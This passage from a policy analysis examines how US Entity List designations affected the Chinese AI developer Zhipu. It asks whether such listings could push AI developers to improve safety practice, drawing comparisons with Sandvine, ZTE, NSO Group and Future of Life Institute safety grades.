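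The World Bank paper seems the best evidence on useful innovation, because it covers many private companies and adjusts for quality. The findings on spending are compatible with it if Beijing pays listed companies to do research that produces less than their old partnerships did. Chinese taxpayers would then bear part of the cost of a listing, and their share wouldn't appear in the company's R&D budget. Being named may not cause the extra spending. Albertson and colleagues cite a study of a 2007 US rule that restricted exports of certain goods to China without naming buyers. Chinese companies exposed to the rule raised R&D spending by about half.

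### What American suppliers lose

A listing also costs the companies that used to sell to the listed one. Liu and colleagues at Peking University found that American suppliers' profits fell and their patents lost value, while Chinese suppliers expanded and earned more. Albertson and colleagues summarize a 2025 study by Crosignani and others with a similar result. After Commerce put a Chinese customer on one of its lists, American suppliers stopped selling to Chinese companies generally, and their market value, profits and employment declined. The customers found new suppliers in China and in third countries.

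If suppliers withdraw from the whole Chinese market, a listing harms many companies that BIS never accused of anything. BIS might accept that harm to keep a sensitive machine away from the army. The harm is harder to justify for office equipment, which the listed company can easily buy from someone else.

### Zhipu's accounts

Zhipu said on the day of its listing that it had ["all the core tech it needs"] to develop AI models, as Yicai's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big* reported. Such statements are common and are weak evidence of a listing's effect. When BIS listed a large group of Chinese chip companies in December 2024, the equipment maker NAURA and the design-software company Empyrean said the effect would be slight or controllable, according to Yicai's *The United States has added more than 130 Chinese companies*.

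Zhipu made a more specific claim in the draft prospectus for its Hong Kong share sale. It said its Entity List designation, which also covers nine subsidiaries, had caused no material harm because the company had not relied on any item subject to the EAR from 2022 to mid-2025. Companies can be held liable for false statements to investors, so this is better evidence than a press release.

The claim is also plausible because Zhipu rents much of its computing power. *深耕 AI 大模型领域，各场景落地拓展业务边界* (2026), a report by the Chinese broker GF Securities, puts Zhipu's spending on computing services at 20 million yuan in 2022 and 1.15 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, about 72 percent of its R&D spending for that period. The Entity List did not cover rented computing, so Zhipu could have trained models on American chips owned by another company, without receiving any itself.

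The accounts that Zhipu published for the share sale show no sudden break. Only the last column falls after the listing.

| Million yuan, except margin | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | First half of 2024 | First half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 57.4 | 124.5 | 312.4 | 44.9 | 190.9 |
| R&D spending | 84.4 | 528.9 | 2,195.4 | 859.2 | 1,594.7 |
| Sales in Southeast Asia of models installed on customers' own machines | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 17.9 |
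| Gross margin on cloud services | 76.1% | 31.0% | 3.4% | 28.6% | −0.4% |

Sales in Southeast Asia were small but growing, so the listing evidently did not drive away every foreign customer. Price competition among Chinese developers seems a more likely cause of the fall in the cloud margin than more expensive computing. The margin had been shrinking for two years before the listing, and computing fees made up almost the same share of the cost of revenue in both half-years, 36.8 percent and 37.6 percent.

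Revenue for the whole of 2025 reached 724 million yuan, according to Bamboo Works' *Listed less than half a year, Knowledge Atlas seeks A-share return* (2026). That does not prove that the listing cost nothing. If Zhipu had suffered the average first-year loss of 35 percent, it would have taken in about 1.1 billion yuan without the listing:

724 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 1,114

Revenue would then have grown by 257 percent in the year, compared with 325 percent in the first half. A loss of that size seems unlikely for a company that says it bought nothing the listing covers, but it is consistent with the accounts.

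Zhipu does not seem to have had trouble raising money. Its Hong Kong share sale, less than a year after it was added to the Entity List, valued it at HK$51.8 billion ($6.7 billion), Caixin (2025) reported. By 10 April 2026 its market value was about HK$347 billion, according to the broker Guosen Securities. In June it was planning to raise another 15 billion yuan in Shanghai (Caixin, *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion*, 2026), although Bamboo Works notes that it had not yet spent more than half of the money from Hong Kong. The Entity List, unlike the Treasury's list, does not stop a company from selling shares to Americans.

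MiniMax is a natural comparison for Zhipu, since BIS has not listed it and it also went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. KGI's *Zhipu AI (2513.HK)* (2026), another broker's report, compares the two, and GF Securities used both MiniMax and SenseTime as benchmarks when it valued Zhipu. But Zhipu mostly sells to Chinese companies and public bodies, while MiniMax earns much of its revenue from consumer apps abroad. Comparing only two companies can't show whether a difference in growth comes from the listing, demand for chat apps or the price of a single popular product.

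Later figures are consistent with the accounts. Zhitong Finance's *The big domestic model has entered a new era* (2026), an investor news item relaying another outlet's report, puts Zhipu's annual recurring revenue at $1 billion in July 2026. That figure projects current sales over a full year, so it isn't directly comparable with Zhipu's 2025 revenue of 724 million yuan (roughly $106 million), but sales had clearly grown several times over.

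### The delays of November 2026

Zhipu, which changed its English name to Z.AI in July 2026, according to HKEX's *Trading Arrangement Notices* (2026), had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that it missed that date, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). One of them said that American developers' safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Zhipu then hoped to finish the model by the end of the year, but the same person said that the new US computing rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

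Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. It expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power.

Neither cause has much to do with the Entity List. OpenAI and Anthropic try to block distillation by any company, and the computing rule applies to every company headquartered in China. Zhipu is on the list and Moonshot isn't, but both face the same two obstacles, which suggests that being listed isn't the main source of Zhipu's trouble.

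The listing could still have contributed indirectly. A company that can't get a license for American servers has more reason to rent computing, and the more it rents, the more a rule on renting would hurt it. But Moonshot depends on overseas computing without having been listed, so the general ban on selling advanced chips to China is enough to explain the dependence. Zhipu's prospectus forecast little harm, provided that US export restrictions did not expand. The computing rule expanded them, although it did not single out Zhipu.

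The account rests on a few anonymous people, and companies have reasons to blame Washington for a late product. GLM-5.5 is to have about 3 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), four times as many as Zhipu's current model. Projects of that size often run late for ordinary engineering reasons. The computing rule had been in force for only a week when the report appeared, so its effects were still forecasts. On 23 November Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says it performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion. If that is right, the delay sets Zhipu back less than it seems.

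### Share prices, law and reputation

When the Pentagon published its 1260H list on 8 June 2026, the New York-traded receipts for Alibaba's shares fell 1 percent, Baidu's fell 2.1 percent and BYD's fell 0.7 percent (O'Keeffe, 2026, *Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, three of China’s biggest companies*). These are ordinary daily movements for large technology companies. Stocks were also falling worldwide over fears of an AI bubble, so the list may not have caused these falls.

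But the June prices probably understate what investors thought the listing would cost, because the Pentagon had briefly posted the same three names in February. If investors already thought a second posting was 80 percent likely, share prices would have reflected four-fifths of the expected cost by June, and a 1 percent fall on the day would imply a total cost of about 5 percent. Nobody knows how likely investors thought it was, which is why economists prefer to study the first day news becomes public.

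A listing can restrict what a company may lawfully do, such as sell to the Pentagon, and it can damage the company's reputation. The legal harm to Alibaba is small. Reputational harm comes from people who could lawfully deal with a company but choose not to. O'Keeffe reports that a 1260H listing serves as a warning to American investors and that many people see it as a sign of harsher restrictions to come.

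An investor who sells for that reason may simply be predicting a future legal cost. That prediction was partly right for Alibaba, as BIS put Alibaba's subsidiary Apex on the Entity List five months later. The departure of Alibaba's lobbyists is also hard to classify. It looks like damage to the company's reputation, but the lobbying rule gave them a legal reason to leave.

WuXi AppTec may eventually offer a cleaner test of what a listing costs a company beyond the legal restrictions, because those ended when it was removed from the 1260H list. Any American customers who left because of the listing and still stay away are doing so because of the company's reputation, or because they expect the Pentagon to list it again.

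## Does a listing change safety practice?

A listing that costs a developer money gives it a reason to change whatever would end the listing. That may or may not include its safety practice, meaning what it does to find and reduce dangers from its models. Developers test their models, build in safeguards, report incidents and publish safety frameworks, which are documents that say which severe dangers they look for and what they will do if they find them. For the Entity List to improve any of this through incentives, four things would have to be true, and a fifth would show that it had worked:

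1. BIS counts safety practice among its reasons for listing or removing a developer.
2. The developer knows what it would have to change.
3. The developer can get off the list by changing it.
4. Staying on the list costs the developer more than the change would.
5. Safety practice at listed developers improved after they were listed, compared with practice at similar unlisted ones.

US officials have made a version of this argument about human rights. When BIS took the Canadian company Sandvine off the Entity List in October 2024, Matthew Borman, a senior Commerce official, said the case showed how the list could "shape corporate behavior". Nobody in government seems to have made the argument about the safety of AI models.

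### Safety and the stated grounds

BIS did not mention model safety when it listed AI developers in 2019 and 2025. The legal test is loose enough to cover the release of a dangerous model, so a cautious developer might improve its safety practice in case BIS starts to consider it. Whether developers do so depends on how they have seen BIS act. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), and BIS listed it eight months later. Nothing suggests that signing led to the listing, but Zhipu's rivals could see that it had not protected the company. The Pentagon designated Anthropic after the company refused to drop two limits on military use, which gives other developers little reason to adopt limits.

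Commerce can also act against a dangerous model without listing anyone. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, reports that in June the department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its public release. The temporary order was an export-control directive that cited national security. The department later placed similar restrictions on an OpenAI model. Because these orders applied to particular models, they are much closer to safety regulation than an Entity List entry is. But a similar order would do little about Zhipu, because other people have already downloaded its open weights.

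### Sandvine, ZTE and NSO Group

Sandvine makes deep packet inspection equipment, which lets a network operator examine internet traffic and block some of it. BIS listed the company in February 2024 because governments had used its products to censor the web and to target activists and dissidents. Access Now, a digital rights group that had given US officials evidence against Sandvine, names Egypt, Belarus and Russia among the governments Sandvine supplied in its statement *Proceed with caution*.

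Sandvine hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to help identify changes to make and argue its case to officials. According to *Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms* (2024), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the company had left 32 non-democratic countries by October and was leaving 24 more. It had also replaced much of its leadership and created a committee to vet business decisions on ethical grounds. Export Compliance Daily reported that Sandvine also planned to hire an adviser who would answer directly to its board. BIS removed Sandvine from the list eight months after adding it, and the Commerce and State Departments promised to monitor its conduct.

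This is the best evidence that a listing can change a company's conduct. Access Now welcomed the commitments but objected to the speed of the removal, since Sandvine had announced the changes only about a month earlier. The company had not finished leaving 24 of the 56 countries, so the committee's decision rested partly on promises. Access Now also credits investors with leading the change of owners and board. The listing may well have prompted the investors to act, but that is hard to establish from one company.

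ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, shows that the United States can force changes on a Chinese company too. BIS put ZTE on the Entity List in March 2016 over a scheme to send American goods to Iran, and removed it a year later, when ZTE pleaded guilty and agreed to pay heavy penalties. In April 2018 BIS found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees involved, some of whom had received bonuses. BIS then imposed a denial order, which cut ZTE off from American goods more completely than a listing does, and ZTE halted its main operations within weeks.

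ZTE settled in June 2018, agreeing to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and replace its board and senior managers. It also accepted a team of outside compliance coordinators for ten years, chosen by BIS and answerable to it. The ban ended in July, but BIS kept the power to reimpose it. President Trump had publicly promised to help the company after speaking to Xi Jinping, so the reforms were probably not the only reason for the reprieve. The coordinators checked ZTE's compliance with export law, which is easier to define than the safety of an AI model.

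NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, has been on the list much longer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021) cited evidence that NSO had developed spyware and supplied it to foreign governments, which used it against journalists, activists and others. The company was still listed in March 2026, according to Panagiotopoulos's *Will NSO’s US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?* (2026), and *Rep. Summer Lee Demands Answers from Dept. of Commerce*, from Lee's office, treated it as sanctioned in May. There has been no public sign of its removal since.

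NSO says it has changed. American investors have bought it, its chief executive has stepped down, and its new chairman is David Friedman, a former US ambassador to Israel and a friend of Trump's. The company says it has a robust human rights framework and ends contracts when it learns of abuse. It also spent at least $7.6 million on lobbying in Washington from 2020 to 2024. Panagiotopoulos points out that an American corporate structure might make the listing redundant, because the list covers only foreign parties. If so, NSO could escape the listing without changing how it sells spyware.

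DAWN, an advocacy group for democracy in the Middle East, argues in *U.S. Commerce Department Do Not Remove Israeli NSO Group from Blacklist* that NSO has not remedied the abuses. NSO also seems to have become less open. According to Villpress' *NSO Group’s 2025 Transparency Report Draws Criticism*, NSO's 2022–2023 disclosures showed that it had suspended or dropped six clients for misuse, which cost it $57 million in revenue, but its 2025 report left out such figures.

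On 2 December 2026 Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, alleged that NSO had full access to what a previous Polish government collected with Pegasus. Starks (2026) notes in *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping* that NSO has long denied having such access. An Amnesty International adviser told Starks that governments have to take the industry's word, with "no transparency nor independent audit".

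| | Sandvine | ZTE | NSO Group | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What US officials objected to | Equipment that governments used for censorship and against activists | Sending American goods to Iran, then lying to BIS | Spyware that governments used against journalists and others | Advancing military modernization through AI research |
| How the company could stop | Leave certain markets | Obey export law | Drop abusive clients | Unclear |
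| Who checks | Commerce and State Departments | Coordinators chosen by BIS | No independent auditor | Nobody |
| Result | Off the list after 8 months | Denial order lifted after 3 months | Apparently still listed after 5 years | Still listed after nearly 2 years |

NSO had a fairly clear accusation to answer and could ask for removal, but it still spent heavily on lobbying. A company will presumably choose whichever route off the list looks easiest. In December 2025 the Treasury lifted separate sanctions on three people linked to Intellexa, another spyware maker. Senators complained in a letter published by the Office of Senator Bennet (2026) and asked for a briefing. If sanctioned people can win relief without visible reform, others on a list have less reason to reform.

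### What the AI listings lack

Sandvine and ZTE could tell which conduct had caused the trouble. BIS's brief military grounds leave Zhipu and BAAI guessing.

Even Sandvine's case is a poor guide for other companies. The formal rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities, Revision of an Entry, and Removal of Entries* (2024), explains the removal only by citing information received and a committee review. The press release lists the reforms but does not specify which were necessary. A developer could ask what is required, as Sandvine did through its lawyers. That seems reasonable for a company that Washington wants to rehabilitate, but less so for a Chinese AI developer, because one department's vote can block a removal and trade talks with Beijing influence what BIS publishes.

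The same rule removed a Chinese company, Hefei Bitland, but only because it had dissolved, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and iFlytek appear to still be on the list seven years after BIS added them. BIS has removed Chinese companies for improving their export compliance, but it seems never to have removed a Chinese AI developer for that reason.

Listed companies also differ in how much they depend on American goods. ZTE could not operate without American chips, while Zhipu seems to have lost little. The average listed company loses much more than Zhipu, but its incentive to improve safety practice also depends on how much doing so would raise its chance of removal from the list.

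Suppose that staying listed will cost a developer 200 million yuan and a serious testing program costs 30 million. As a way off the list, the program pays for itself only if it raises the chance of removal by more than:

30 ÷ 200 = 15 percentage points

If the listing were ten times as costly, the threshold would fall to 1.5 points. But BIS has not listed anyone for poor testing, so the real increase is probably close to zero, and a harsher listing would do little to encourage testing. The company would do better to spend the 30 million on lawyers or on replacing American suppliers.

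ZTE's settlement required it to give outsiders access to its records. A Chinese developer might find such terms harder to accept now, because China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies from giving foreign enforcement agencies data stored in China without official approval. The Chinese government could therefore block an arrangement that the developer itself would accept.

### Zhipu and its unlisted rivals

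A listing could still improve safety without any of these incentives, for example by embarrassing a company into being more careful. Published evidence allows a rough check. Zhipu has been on the Entity List since January 2025, while DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, the Alibaba division that develops Qwen, are not on it.

The Future of Life Institute has graded AI developers on safety four times. In the latest round, seven outside experts graded nine companies using public documents, model test results and survey answers from any companies that responded.

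| Edition | Zhipu (listed) | DeepSeek (unlisted) | Alibaba Cloud (unlisted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | D | Not graded | Not graded |
| July 2025 | F | F | Not graded |
| December 2025 | D | D | D− |
| July 2026 | D− | F | D− |

The evidence cutoff for the July 2026 edition was 3 June, five days before the Pentagon put Alibaba on the 1260H list, so Alibaba counts as unlisted throughout.

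Zhipu's overall score in July 2026 was 0.88 on a scale that runs to 4.3, and Alibaba Cloud's was 0.87. The two had the same grades in five of the six areas the panel assessed. In the sixth, governance and accountability, Zhipu got an F and Alibaba Cloud got a D−. Neither company has published a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy. DeepSeek scored lower than both, at 0.47.

These grades don't show an improvement at Zhipu, and they are weak evidence that the listing did any harm. The institute graded no unlisted Chinese company before Zhipu's listing, so there is no earlier gap to compare with the later one. The indicators and some of the experts changed between editions, which may explain why Zhipu went from D to F and back to D. The panel can't see unpublished work, and Zhipu probably looked more open than the other Chinese companies because it was the only one to answer the survey.

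Chinese law explains the grades better than the list does. The institute wrote of all three companies that the rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". Developers in China must assess the security of their public services before launch, label generated content, and report unlawful content and misuse to the authorities. Fines can reach 50 million yuan or 5 percent of turnover. But no binding national rule yet covers dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model, and the three companies publish least on these subjects.

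In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), Zhipu and the other signatories promised to publish a framework for severe risks by the Paris summit of February 2025. Zhipu had published none by June 2026. The listing may not be the reason, although BIS listed Zhipu less than a month before the deadline. The French developer Mistral signed the same commitments and is on no American list, and it hasn't published a framework either.

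Zhipu has published a little more than its Chinese rivals in other ways. The report on its GLM-5 model says that the released version is the one that went through the final round of safety evaluations, but gives no details. The institute found no comparable statement from DeepSeek or Alibaba about testing for biological and chemical dangers. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, also signed a public statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. The report and the signing both came after the listing, but Zhipu had already gone further than its rivals by signing in Seoul, so its behavior looks like a continuation of earlier practice.

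Unlisted companies have made promises too. In December 2024, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies signed domestic AI safety commitments, which the Carnegie Endowment found strikingly similar to the Seoul commitments. They cover red-teaming (in which testers attack a model to find severe threats), openness about what models can do, and internal structures for security. DeepSeek was not on any list when it signed, and it has published no framework since. Signing is evidently a weak predictor of what a company does next, whether or not it is listed.

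Moonshot, which the institute does not grade and BIS has never listed, is the most interesting comparison because it gave up some performance. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training to limit misuse, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. Zhipu, which is listed, released the open-weight model whose hacking abilities worried American officials in September.

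The change at Moonshot was modest. The previous model had scored 33 percent. Without the change, the new model would have gained 57.5 points, but it gained 48, so Moonshot removed about a sixth of the increase. Anyone who downloads the weights could also train the model further on cyberattack material, though that takes more work than switching off its refusals.

The threat of sanctions may have led Moonshot to remove cyberattack material, even though BIS never acted on it. Officials had warned of sanctions in July, after the White House accused the company over chips and distillation. A threat can be a better incentive than a listing because the company still has something to lose. But the accusation had nothing to do with hacking, so Moonshot could not answer it by removing cyberattack material. Chinese hacking rules, concern about customers or its own staff's judgment would also explain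 the decision. We can't tell from one company's choice which explanation is right, but the case does show that a Chinese developer can reduce a model's dangerous abilities without being listed.

### Ways a listing could make safety worse

A listing makes private contact between safety researchers harder because of the license requirement for unpublished material and funders' bans. How much this harms safety work depends on the task. Outsiders can test an open-weight model without its developer's help, as the US standards agency did with Zhipu's, but they need the developer's cooperation to fix the model for everyone or to test the next one before release.

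Developers may also have less reason to publish test results. The End-User Review Committee can use facts from any source, so a developer's own honest report that its model can help with cyberattacks or weapons could support a decision to list the company or keep it listed. Publishing nothing avoids giving the committee that evidence, and no company has come off the list because of good test results. A careful lawyer would therefore advise a Chinese developer to test privately and say little.

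There is little evidence that listings have made Chinese developers publish less about safety. Zhipu answered a long safety survey from an American nonprofit after its listing, and Moonshot's hacking score is public. Some of the silence has a domestic cause. Beijing told DeepSeek not to talk to the media without approval, according to a Reuters report that the institute cites. Chinese developers also published little about severe dangers before 2025. The effect could still be growing, because American officials only began to treat the hacking abilities of Chinese open-weight models as an urgent problem in 2026, so publishing a test report is riskier for a developer now than it was in 2024.

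A listing can also reduce funding for safety work. A company that loses revenue has to cut something, and safety testing brings in no customers. Chinese developers don't publish their safety budgets, so whether they make such cuts is unknown.

### A list built around safety

A government that wanted to use designation to improve safety would have to change most of the Entity List's rules.

| | Entity List now | A list built around safety |
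|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Acting against US interests, or posing a significant risk of it | Specific published failures, such as releasing a highly capable model without testing it for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons |
| Notice | None before the listing | The evidence in advance, with time to reply |
| Review date | The committee goes through the list regularly, but an entry stays unless it votes to remove it | An entry lapses after a year unless the committee votes to renew it |
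| Way off | A unanimous vote on the company's general assurances | Passing a stated test, which an independent laboratory checks |
| Safety work | License needed to send unpublished tests or technical warnings | Exempt |

Some criteria already exist in law. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, New York requires it within 72 hours, and the European Union's code of practice describes how to test for severe risks. A list could apply these criteria to foreign developers that sell in those markets, which would be fairer than inventing rules for Chinese companies alone.

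Advance notice of a listing lets a company stockpile goods, but that matters much less if the aim is safety. If a developer spends the notice period testing its model and repairing its safeguards, the government no longer needs to list it. An emergency exception to the notice period could cover a developer about to publish dangerous model weights, since nobody can recall them afterwards.

Published criteria would also be awkward to apply. If the test were a failing grade from the Future of Life Institute in July 2026, the list would include DeepSeek and the French company Mistral but not Zhipu, which is on the Entity List and narrowly avoided failing. Elon Musk's xAI also failed but would stay off because it is American, which would give Beijing a good argument that the list was about nationality. The best grade, Anthropic's, was only a C+, and the institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google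 DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models become too dangerous. A government would have to decide whether to ask more of foreign developers than of its own.

Companies could also satisfy a badly chosen criterion on paper. xAI has published a framework and still failed, partly because it has no procedure linking the framework's thresholds to release decisions. A useful criterion would therefore require test results that outsiders can reproduce, which is possible for open-weight models, and give less weight to documents.

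The government would also need a penalty that matters to the developer, and access to computing power matters much more to Chinese developers than access to ordinary American goods. BIS already reviews applications under its November 2026 computing rule case by case, so it could make a license conditional on testing before release, without using a list. The developer would know what it had to do to get the computing power. BIS has not proposed this, and its officials are probably not equipped to judge model tests. The US standards agency, which has already tested Zhipu's model, could judge the tests instead.
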